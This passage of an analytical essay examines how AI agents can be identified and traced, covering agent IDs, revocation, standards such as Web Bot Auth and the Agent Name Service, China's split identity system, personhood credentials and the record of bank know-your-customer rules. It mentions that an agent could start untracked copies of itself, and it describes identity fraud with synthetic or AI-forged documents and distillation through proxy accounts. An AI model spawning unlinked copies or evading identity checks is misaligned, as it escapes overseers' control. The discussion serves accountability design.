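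Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on an ID. For the shop, they are:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The stated author really wrote it.
3. It belongs to the agent that presents it.
4. The shop trusts the author.

An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID in transit and the second by forging one. Encrypted connections and digital signatures defend well against both. The intruder would do better to copy the security firm's genuine ID and attach it to his own agent, which breaks the third condition. To prevent this, the ID has to be bound to what the agent sends, which can be done by including the agent's public key in the ID and having the agent sign every request. A copied ID is then useless without the private key. The intruder would have to steal the key or take over the firm's agent, and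 in either case the evidence would lead to the firm.

No signature can satisfy the fourth condition. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues discuss certification, in which an auditor or another party vouches for some property of an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has or whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. Some of these claims are easy enough to check. But no one can currently establish that an agent will never break a safety rule, and a certificate saying so could create false confidence.

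Website certificates have a discouraging history. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. Research they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This is adverse selection, in which a certificate that is easy to get attracts those who most need to look respectable. Certificates for agents could have the same effect unless somebody supervises the certifiers.

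### How detailed the records should be

He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, stored record tied to an agent's identity. The system's designer chooses how large this set is. An agent might prove its identity once when it connects, again at every call (each request for a service to do something), or in every message. The system He and colleagues built for China requires proof at every call, but only at services that demand accountability. Other services may accept calls without proof.

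The choice affects revocation as well as evidence. Suppose the firm's agent sends the shop 3,000 requests in one session, at one per second. After ten minutes the firm discovers that someone has hijacked the agent. It can no longer control the agent directly, so it revokes the delegation.

| Level of record | What the shop can prove afterwards | Further requests the server might accept |
|---|---|---|
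| None | Only what its ordinary logs show | 2,400 |
| Per session | The firm's agent opened the session | 2,400 |
| Per call | The firm's agent made each call | 0 |
| Per message | The firm's agent sent the exact content of each message | 0 |

The zeros hold only if the server checks the delegation's current status every time. South and colleagues warn that a service can save time by accepting a token without the full login procedure, but then can't be sure that the token is still fresh. A server that checks only the signature and the expiry date would accept a revoked delegation until it expired. Short expiry times reduce the damage but require more frequent renewals. Revocation also can't undo the 600 requests that the server has already accepted.

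More detailed records make it easier to build a profile of an agent and, through it, of a person. He and colleagues call this linkability. An agent in their system uses one public identifier everywhere, so each service can connect everything the agent has done there, and several services could combine their records. Suppose a family's agent books medical appointments, orders a pushchair and compares mortgages. Each business learns one fact, but together they could infer that a couple is expecting a baby and wants to move. They might not need a name from the register, since the delivery address would probably be enough to identify the couple. He and colleagues concede that an agent's behaviour can reveal its owner in this way and that no identity system can prevent it.

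Moving from session records to call records may reduce privacy less than this suggests. A shop can normally connect the requests within a session already, because they arrive over the same connection or from the same account. Much of the loss of privacy comes from using a lasting identifier. However, per-call signatures make a record more convincing to outsiders than the shop's own log, which helps the shop in court but would also help anyone who wanted to sell or leak the record.

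Using an agent may also reveal more than browsing does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If the agent shares those instructions to prove that it is acting within its authority, the airline learns all of this. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation might include a summary of the agent's goal so that services can direct it to the right place. This seems convenient for ordinary flight bookings but unwise in a case like hers.

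The identity provider could also observe an agent, because with OpenID Connect it handles the logins and can follow the agent from one service to the next. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the agent presents directly and that can be limited to the facts a service needs. These are better for privacy, but developers would have to rebuild features that login systems already have, such as renewal and revocation. Other designs, including He and colleagues' split-knowledge binding, hide the owner from the services but not from a court.

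### Sub-agents that share a key

An agent may divide a job among sub-agents. The security firm's agent might start one to list open ports, another to try default passwords and a third to test the search box. In He and colleagues' system, sub-agents that share their parent's connector (the program that links them to the identity service) also share the same keys. Their signatures can't be told apart from the parent's, so a trace leads to the group but can't show which member acted.

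If the password tester strays to the neighbouring company, the neighbour can still trace the request to the firm, which is probably all it needs for a lawsuit. But because the sub-agents share a key, the firm can't tell from the signatures which one strayed and has to rely on its own logs. It also can't revoke one sub-agent's access without stopping the other two. If an attacker had taken over one sub-agent, the firm would struggle to show which actions were the attacker's.

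The obvious remedy is to give each sub-agent its own key and a narrower delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes cryptographic methods that prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. The parent could then let the password tester reach only the login page. Chan and colleagues' ID proposal would also link each sub-agent's ID to its parent's, so an investigator could follow the chain in either direction.

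Separate identities allow more precise revocation. The survey describes VERA, a system that represents delegations as a network and can remove a single connection. Suppose two testers have authorised the same report-writing agent. If the firm withdraws one tester's authorisation, the agent can keep working under the other's. With a shared key, the firm could not cut off one tester without cutting off everyone.

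All of this depends on the parent agent declaring its sub-agents. Chan and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An agent could start a copy of itself through an ordinary paid account with a model provider, and the copy's requests would carry no link to the parent unless someone had built the system to add one.

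Sub-tasks can also cross company boundaries. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent that asks another organisation's accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies by stating exactly what permission it understands the request to cover, such as read-only access to the amounts and supplier names in one set of transactions. The user or the first agent approves this, and both sides keep a record. This would catch many misunderstandings early, but if the first agent gives the approval, no person has checked the permission.

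### Standards at the end of 2026

No single standard covers the whole path from the tester to the shop's stored record. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, a program signs parts of each web request and indicates where its operator publishes the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. This is a large improvement on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself, because any attacker can copy that text. But the signature identifies only whoever controls the published key, often the company that runs the agent service. It doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction or show that the customer had permission.

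The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a system for naming and registering AI agents. It became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, on 10 November 2026. It builds on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, and on the certificates that websites already use. Its seven specification documents cover naming, registration, public logs, monitoring for unauthorised changes and how agents verify one another. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes these documents as drafts under active development.

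An ANS check shows that an agent belongs to a domain, that its registration is current and that it holds the right key. In the website's example, the agent's name combines a version number with a domain, which suggests that the name refers to a software release more than to one running copy. A domain isn't a legal person either. The intruder could register a respectable-sounding domain, give his agent a valid ANS name and pass all three checks. The shop would have reliable evidence of which domain the agent came from, but would need the domain registrar or a court to find out who was behind it.

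In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that NIST's cybersecurity centre started a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in 2026. They interpret this as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. That is plausible, but starting a project does not commit NIST to a particular design or date.

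Flanagan describes IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco where delegation was one of the subjects. The groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying software workloads held a joint session, and a separate exploratory session covered "Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability". Participants in the joint session discussed an old ambiguity in OAuth, whose identifiers don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. The ambiguity rarely matters for a calendar service, but an ID meant for one running agent depends on the distinction.

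Flanagan argues that services should first decide why they want to identify an agent, since the purpose determines what they need to know. A website that wants to manage its traffic may need to know only that a visitor is a program. A service that grants access needs proof of authority, which doesn't always require the name of the person who gave it. A victim who wants compensation needs a legal identity. If the standards bundle these needs together, people will give up more privacy than most transactions require.

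### Who has a reason to identify an agent?

Adoption is hard to measure. The Linux Foundation counts eleven organisations that support ANS, and one agent directory can already verify ANS identities, but neither fact shows how many agents use them. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. That figure includes service accounts, access keys and automated workflows. Even an agent with a key to its employer's database may be anonymous to every outside website it visits. Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary under present law. He and colleagues give no usage figures because they wrote before its public launch.

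Agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, but those parties have little reason to do so until agents carry IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems* that services start with modest incentives. For example, a payment service could admit agents without IDs but limit how often they act. Model companies could make adoption easier. South and colleagues point out that a company such as OpenAI or Google could act as the identity provider for its own agents and register each one in the background, so that users would hardly notice. Websites that also serve ordinary programs would still find it hard to require IDs, because those programs don't have them.

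The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows that the incentives can also point the other way. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and the public argument began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that barred the agent from buying on its site while the lawsuit continued.

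On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted that order. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

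The underlying lawsuit was still continuing in August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026). Rijo describes retailers as facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar", which seems to go further than the injunction ruling justifies. The court was judging Amazon's likely success on a claim under hacking laws, and other claims or a full trial could turn out differently.

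Amazon presumably knew who the customers in the dispute were, because an agent that buys something for a user needs an account, a payment method and a delivery address. If a purchase went wrong, Amazon could find the person behind it without any agent ID. But it couldn't easily tell whether the person or the software was clicking. An agent can therefore be traceable to a person without identifying itself as an agent.

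Perplexity also had a commercial reason not to label its agent, since a website can block a labelled agent much more easily. Flanagan observes that agents threaten some existing business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without the user seeing an advertisement. If retailers use identification to turn such agents away, developers will be reluctant to provide it, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling gives retailers less legal leverage to demand it. Retailers might do better to offer something in return for identification. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher request limits, which would give an honest shopping agent a reason to use them.

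## Can an agent be traceable without revealing its owner to everyone?

People who use agents have their own reason to resist identification. If every action were recorded under the user's name, any company or government that collected the records could track most of what a person delegates. Flanagan lists tasks people might give an agent, such as using websites despite a disability, finding affordable housing or working out whether they can afford to retire.

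*AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for agents to prove their identity without a central authority, leaves privacy to future work, though it acknowledges that repeated checks can expose sensitive patterns in an agent's behaviour. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception might resort to identification systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of her online activity.

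But full anonymity also harms people. Suppose a woman's agent sells a camera on an online marketplace, takes the buyer's money and never sends the camera. The buyer needs some way to reach her. As long as her sales go normally, though, neither the marketplace nor its advertisers need to know who she is.

### How China splits the link between two agencies

The Chinese system that He and colleagues helped to build tries to serve both the seller and the buyer. For the camera seller, its split-knowledge binding works as follows:

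1. She opens an application run by the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It redirects her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but not her name. SIC always receives the same number for her, while any other organisation would receive a different one.
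3. She installs SIC's connector where her agent runs. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a signed credential that links the key to her, still without knowing her name.
4. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent contacts the marketplace, it presents fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The marketplace checks the proof and keeps it.

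To trace the agent, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the reference number behind the agent's address, then compels the ministry to match that number to a name.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | The agent's address and stored proofs | Anything that identifies the owner |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, online location and public key | Any link to the owner |
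| SIC | The reference number and every agent linked to it | The owner's name |
| Ministry | The reference number and the owner's name | Any record of her agents |

Companies that own agents go through the official business register instead, since their identities are mostly public anyway.

The split protects well against theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that any database has a 2% chance of being breached each year. Over ten years, a single database of agents and owners would have an 18% chance of leaking. If the two agencies' breaches were independent, the chance that both halves leaked would be about 3%. Even halves stolen years apart could be matched, because the reference number doesn't change.

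The split also limits what the marketplace can do about a dishonest seller. It can block her agent, but she can link another without a new identity check, and the marketplace can't tell that the same person owns both. This weakens bans and reputations, as He and colleagues acknowledge. SIC can cut off all the agents behind one reference number without learning a name, at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues leave open which agencies qualify and how an owner could appeal.

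The buyer can't trace the seller himself either, because only judicial and law-enforcement authorities may start a trace. He and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that private unmasking would also help the businesses that the system is meant to protect owners from. The restriction seems reasonable for a large fraud, but few buyers would pursue a legal process involving two government agencies over a $200 camera, so many small harms would probably go untraced.

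### Launch and registration

He and colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026, but public reports from the second half of the year do not confirm one. Chinese media instead covered launches of other schemes. In July, 第一财经's business news report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) described a first batch of more than 2,000 agent identity codes issued under new national standards. In October, CNNIC and the cloud company Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform built on domain names, certificates and public logs, much like the Agent Name Service. The participants listed in IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) include neither SIC nor the Ministry of Public Security.

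The agent system depends on the ministry's identity service for people, which is running. By May 2025, 6 million people had activated its IDs, according to China Daily's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). The only account of the agent system itself comes from its builders and operators, who acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce it. The account's first author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the system. He and his colleagues have promised to report how often authorities trace agents, if the government clears the figures. They also promised not to treat a low number as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

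Registration in this system was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, but other Chinese rules suggest that identifying agents may become compulsory. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. The notice states that agents used on these devices should carry a unique identity code, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Ma (2026), in *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, reports that the standard for these codes will later become mandatory. The codes belong to a different scheme, so this doesn't make registration with SIC compulsory. But He and colleagues accept that a legal duty to register would require reassessing whether their system is appropriate.

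### A state that can compel both agencies

The main objection to the split is that both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues concede that a state with legal power over both can identify any linked agent's owner, and that no technical control would block an improper request. If the law allowed bulk requests, one order to each agency could identify all of these owners. An official could presumably also use the records in reverse, starting with a journalist's name, getting her reference number from the ministry and asking SIC for all her agents.

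Such abuse would be difficult to detect. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody, including an oversight body, can currently combine the logs to see which agent led to which person. The authorities don't notify the owner, so she wouldn't know to complain.

He and colleagues reply that no major jurisdiction allows untraceable financial or contractual activity at scale. They argue that a system nobody can ever trace provides immunity, so the choice is how to constrain tracing. The split keeps names away from every business, and tracing requires two legal demands that leave records in two places. In escrow, someone holds the identity and releases it only under set conditions. Their advice is "do not deploy escrow here" where courts don't credibly restrain the tracing authority. They decline to judge whether China meets that test.

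The first part of this reply is persuasive for selling a camera, but less so for reading about an illness, which people can now do without proving who they are. How much privacy they lose therefore depends on how many services start to demand proof of identity. The two legal demands may also be a smaller obstacle than they sound, because the Ministry of Public Security already holds the names and also runs China's police. Officers investigating a case may belong to that ministry, and would then need only SIC's half from outside.

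He and colleagues don't discuss Chinese courts, which leaves the most important condition unresolved. Public scrutiny is another way to expose abuse, but Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports that censors removed online criticism of the plan for the underlying ID, including fears that a voluntary ID would become compulsory. This doesn't show how judges behave, but it suggests that complaints about tracing might not circulate freely either.

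The claim that such an ID protects users' privacy from businesses has slightly more support. According to The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns*, an academic writing for a public security bureau claimed that pilots of the ID for people had cut user data collection by 89%. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't measure what the state can learn.

He and his colleagues recommend an independent overseer, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics. Each agency could start by publishing how many requests it received, which would not require combining the logs.

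### Wallets and shared keys

He and his colleagues compare the split with two other designs. In the first, the owner controls her own credentials. The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app that holds signed statements about a person and lets her choose which facts to show. The camera seller could prove that she is an adult without giving her name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies the same idea, called selective disclosure, to credentials held by agents.

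This gives the buyer little help if the seller has disclosed nothing useful and refuses to do so afterwards, because the wallet has no built-in way for a court to get her name. The marketplace could demand her name before each sale, but then it would hold the information she wanted to keep from it. He and colleagues add that choosing what to disclose may be impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions. Standing instructions, such as always proving age but never giving an address, could probably solve much of that.

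The wallet doesn't completely prevent tracking either. EU law forbids issuers from obtaining data that would let them track a user's transactions, unless the user authorises it. But under the current formats, a credential carries the same issuer signature every time the user shows it. An issuer that sees the signature, perhaps because a shop shares its records, can link the purchase to the user. Single-use credentials would stop two shops from matching signatures, but an issuer that kept copies could still recognise each one.

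The other design is a threshold scheme, which divides the power to reveal a name among n parties so that any k of them can do it together and fewer than k cannot. With k = 3 and n = 5, the parties might be two courts, a data protection authority, a bar association and a consumer group. If each party independently agrees to an improper trace with probability q, the chance that enough of them agree is

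P = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties from n. The table supposes that q is 10% and that each party has a 95% chance of being available for a proper trace.

| Who must cooperate | Improper trace succeeds | Proper trace can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two agencies | 1% | 90% |
| Any three of five parties | 0.9% | 99.9% |
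| Any four of five parties | 0.05% | 98% |

On these figures, three of five is hardly safer than two of two, though it is much more reliable. Four of five is both safer and more reliable than two of two. But this assumes that the parties decide independently. He and colleagues point out that the state would in practice appoint them, and if one minister could instruct all five, adding parties would achieve very little.

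A threshold scheme still has an advantage that these numbers don't measure. SIC and the ministry each hold a readable half of the link, which an official could copy. In a threshold scheme, nobody can read the name until enough parties use their keys. He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own system. Their split came from the ministry's existing identity service, which already returned reference numbers instead of names, and a threshold scheme would have required changes to that national service.

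| Design | Who can learn the seller's name | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Split between agencies | A legal authority that compels both | Legal procedure |
| Wallet | Anyone she tells; an issuer might link her purchases | Her own choices and the EU ban on tracking |
| Threshold scheme | Any k of the n parties together | Cryptography, if fewer than k are willing to abuse it |

He and his colleagues would choose between the split and the wallet mainly by whether the owner has more reason to fear businesses, which favors the split, or the state, which favors the wallet. This is sensible for one person but harder to apply to a country, because a shopper may worry mostly about advertisers and a dissident about the police, and a single national system can't give both of them the better design.

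### Would agent commerce divide at borders?

He and colleagues also predict that trade between agents registered in different countries would fragment at the boundary between countries with the rule of law and countries without it. They argue that this would happen because a country whose courts restrain the state must refuse tracing requests from a country without such courts, unless the requests meet its own standards of due process. They propose to test the prediction against the agreements that countries eventually make to recognise each other's agent identities.

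When they wrote, no such agreements existed for agents, so there is very little evidence to test the prediction against. The lack of agreements between China and Europe supports it only weakly, because Europe and the United States had none with each other either. The prediction would have stronger support if countries with strong courts recognised one another's agents but still excluded agents from other countries.

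Chinese organisations are trying to make their schemes work abroad. According to IT168, an agent registered once on the CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud platform is supposed to be verifiable worldwide. The backers of the identity codes plan to promote their standards in Southeast Asia, 第一财经 reports. If these efforts succeed, the boundaries may follow trade ties more than the quality of courts. But verifying an agent is much easier than tracing its owner. A French shop could check a Chinese agent's signature in milliseconds and still have no way to learn the owner's name.

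Trade also may not fragment as predicted, even if a country ought to refuse some tracing requests. A government might honour doubtful requests to protect its exports. Or it might refuse them all and trade could still continue, because a marketplace can hold the buyer's money until the camera arrives. Fragmentation seems more likely for transactions where a later lawsuit is the only real protection, such as long service contracts.

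### Proving that a person exists without naming her

Personhood credentials let someone prove that she is a real person without revealing anything else about herself. Adler and colleagues require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that she appear at each service under a different pseudonym that nobody can link to her others, even if the issuer and the services share their records. She might enrol once with a passport or tax number and then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything more.

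They prefer several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part online. A person could then hold several credentials, but only a limited number. If the marketplace accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, the camera seller can open at most three accounts.

She could also use a credential to vouch for her agent. If the agent cheats a buyer, the marketplace can suspend the credential on its own site, and she can't simply return with a new agent. This lets the marketplace ban a person without knowing her name, which it can't do under the Chinese split. But the buyer still has nobody to sue, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. Holding her name in escrow could give the buyer someone to sue, but she would lose the guarantee that nobody can trace her.

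Credentials may not remain voluntary in practice. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy owners to verify their agents, which would make services suspicious of unverified ones. The same pressure to enrol could build under the Chinese system without any change in the law. It would fall hardest on people who can't enrol. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identification document, although issuers could rely on other evidence.

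World, an identity company co-founded by Sam Altman, has already released a commercial version for agents. Its AgentKit lets a verified person delegate her proof of personhood to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World built its user base by offering cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). Adler and colleagues caution that cryptocurrency tokens can complicate the financial relationship between an issuer and its users. Two of their paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI, which Altman runs.

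They also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. A limit on accounts per credential makes this less profitable but can't stop someone from renting out the few she is allowed. Such a proof shows a website that a person once agreed to back the agent, but not whether she still controls it.

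## What do know-your-customer rules achieve, and do they carry over to agents?

Banks have spent decades trying to find out who really controls an account, often against the customer's wishes. In the United States, the rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records for investigators and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe how the rules grew, first with the war on drugs and then after the attacks of September 2001, when banks stopped resisting a general duty to check on their customers. Nearly every other country now has similar rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the standards and reviews each country's laws.

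### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose the intruder from the break-in has found a buyer for the shop's customer list and needs somewhere to receive the $20,000. He sets up a company and asks a bank for an account in its name. A bank that follows the rules does four things:

1. It identifies the customer, by asking for the company's papers and the identity document of whoever opens the account.
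2. It looks for the beneficial owner, meaning the real person who owns or controls the company.
3. It monitors the account and compares the payments with what it would expect from such a business.
4. If something looks wrong, it sends the authorities a suspicious activity report, without telling the customer.

The first two steps are attribution and the last two are inspection, and each kind depends on the other. A payment of $20,000 from a stranger is ordinary for a car dealer but odd for a student, so the bank can't judge the payment without knowing whose account it is. A copy of the customer's passport is also of little use to the police until suspicious payments lead them to look at it. Strictly speaking, KYC is only the identity checks, but most of the evidence concerns the whole system, so it is hard to say how much those checks contribute.

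### What the system costs and catches

According to Judge and Kashyap, US firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. They can't tell from the data whether the growth reflects better detection or defensive reporting. In *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, Levi (2020) thinks it reasonable to attribute such reports to blind obedience and fear of punishment for missing something. Judge and Kashyap also cite an industry survey that estimated the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022.

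In return, investigators get a large store of records, which they use. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed more than 5,000 staff at the six agencies that use the reports most, and 72% said the reports helped them with existing cases. The tax authority's criminal investigators found a related filing on a main suspect in over 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. This suggests that the records help once an investigation has begun. It doesn't show that the filings led to the cases, because with millions of reports a year, many suspects would have one anyway.

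Ronald Pol, who studies policy effectiveness, reached a much harsher verdict in a 2020 paper. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes its main figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that crime generates each year, a success rate of 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, over a hundred times as much as authorities recover. Judge and Kashyap cite slightly higher estimates of the success rate, 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol in 2016.

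All of these rates divide the amount governments seize, which they can count fairly reliably, by the total amount of criminal money, which is largely guesswork. Levi describes the global totals as "facts by repetition". Pol concedes, in an abstract reposted in Climateer Invest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive.

The amount seized is also uncertain. Convictions in US tax investigators' cases alone led to $7.7 billion in asset seizures over three years, or about $2.6 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with Pol's worldwide total of $3 billion. Those may have been unusual years, or Pol's figure may be too low. Even if the true amount were five times Pol's, criminals would still keep 99.5% of the money, so the conclusion that authorities recover very little is fairly safe.

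### Why seizures reveal little about deterrence

A low seizure rate doesn't show that the rules fail to prevent crime. Suppose they cut the world's criminal proceeds from $6 trillion a year to $3 trillion, and the police seize 0.1% of the proceeds either way. The rules would have halved criminal proceeds without changing the seizure rate. Judge and Kashyap make a similar point about the amounts seized, which could be small because the system deters people or large because crime is everywhere.

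Pol partly accepts this. Pol's earlier paper *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018) treats the seizure rate only as an interim proxy for effectiveness, and an article on interest.co.nz classes arrests and seizures as outputs, distinct from crime prevention, which is the aim of good policing. Pol complains that the system has never had a measurable goal for reducing crime. Levi agrees that officials assume the preventive effect without measuring it. Countries instead report how many suspicious transactions they flagged or how many launderers they prosecuted. They can raise the second number by adding laundering charges against people they would have prosecuted for drugs or fraud anyway.

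Lampson's condition, that a crime stops being worthwhile when the gain is less than the punishment multiplied by its probability, helps to separate the possible effects. At Pol's seizure rate of 0.1%, the intruder should expect to lose $20 of his $20,000, which would deter nobody. But that rate leaves out two other possible effects. The account records could help to convict him, and a prison sentence would be far worse for him than losing the money. He may also have to pay someone to launder the money. If a launderer charges 10%, an invented but not absurd figure, he loses $2,000, a hundred times the expected loss from seizure.

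How much know-your-customer rules hinder a criminal depends on whether he needs clean money. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models his decision by including the value of dirty income that he spends or invests directly. Someone who can pay his rent and groceries in cash from $20,000 has little reason to use a bank, but someone with $20 million has much more, so the rules presumably affect large operations more. Levi also raises the possibility that the same amount of crime would continue, spread among more criminals who each have less to hide. On current evidence, nobody knows how much crime the rules prevent.

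### Asking for a company without showing a passport

It is easier to measure whether firms carry out the identity checks. For *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), researchers posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for customers. They asked for a shell company, which has no real business of its own but can hold a bank account, and asked which identity documents they would need. They sent about 7,100 requests around 2010–11 and another 5,400 in 2020–21.

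| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm wanted a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm wanted an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification. A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms to get such an offer in that round, and about 10 in the round ten years later. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small decline may not reflect a real change, but a decade of new rules produced no visible improvement. The offers were made by email, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

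Firms in the countries that wrote the rules complied less often than firms in the tax havens those countries had criticised. In the first round, it took more than 25 approaches to find an untraceable company offshore, compared with about 10 in rich OECD countries. Few US firms replied, but over 40% of those that did offered a company without asking for identification. Findley and colleagues found that many offshore centres had tightened their laws under foreign pressure and that firms in places with stricter laws tended to comply more, so sustained pressure on small jurisdictions seems to work.

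Official country ratings are a poor guide to how firms behave. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared FATF's country grades with the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The grades for checking customers explained virtually none of the variation between firms, and the grade for identifying beneficial owners explained less than 4%.

Banks did little better at distinguishing risky customers from safe ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine the suspicious ones more closely, but they replied, offered accounts and asked for the owner's identity at nearly the same rates for both. The size of the promised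 business made no difference either, so greed doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that banks were following routines.

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies requesting identity papers didn't specify that the papers had to be the beneficial owner's, so any representative's passport would have met the request.

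These experiments complicate Pol's argument. Pol suspects that the design of the laws is at fault, and calls it "a convenient fiction" to blame banks for applying them badly. But if many firms barely carry out the checks, we can't tell from the low seizure rate what would happen if they did. The rate might rise, or criminals might move elsewhere. Judge and Kashyap note that as US banks came under closer scrutiny, laundered money had more reason to flow through other money businesses, where supervision is far weaker.

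### Other people's names

The intruder could pass an identity check in several ways, and his choice affects how easily an investigator can trace him. He could pay a cousin to act as the company's director. The cousin, a straw principal, has a genuine passport and would pass even a careful check, but the police may later persuade him to say who paid him. A stolen identity leads the investigator only to a victim who knows nothing, and a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details, doesn't lead to a real person at all.

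An official register doesn't solve this if it accepts whatever people enter. Findley and colleagues found an entry in the UK's company register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Owners had to declare themselves but, at the time, didn't have to provide proof.

AI probably lowers the cost of some of these methods more than others. Image models can produce a plausible passport scan or face, and an agent can fill in forms and answer routine questions for thousands of invented people. That threatens checks that only require uploading a picture, which is all that many of the firms in the experiments asked for. AI helps much less against checks done in person or against a government's own records. A straw principal, such as the cousin, also still has to be paid and might talk, so AI should reduce the cost of straw principals less than the cost of synthetic identities. How far prices have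 actually fallen would have to be measured.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from doing it with Claude. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

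According to Anthropic, the companies used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Such a reseller hides its customers much as a shell company hides its owners, since even a perfectly verified account would identify only the reseller.

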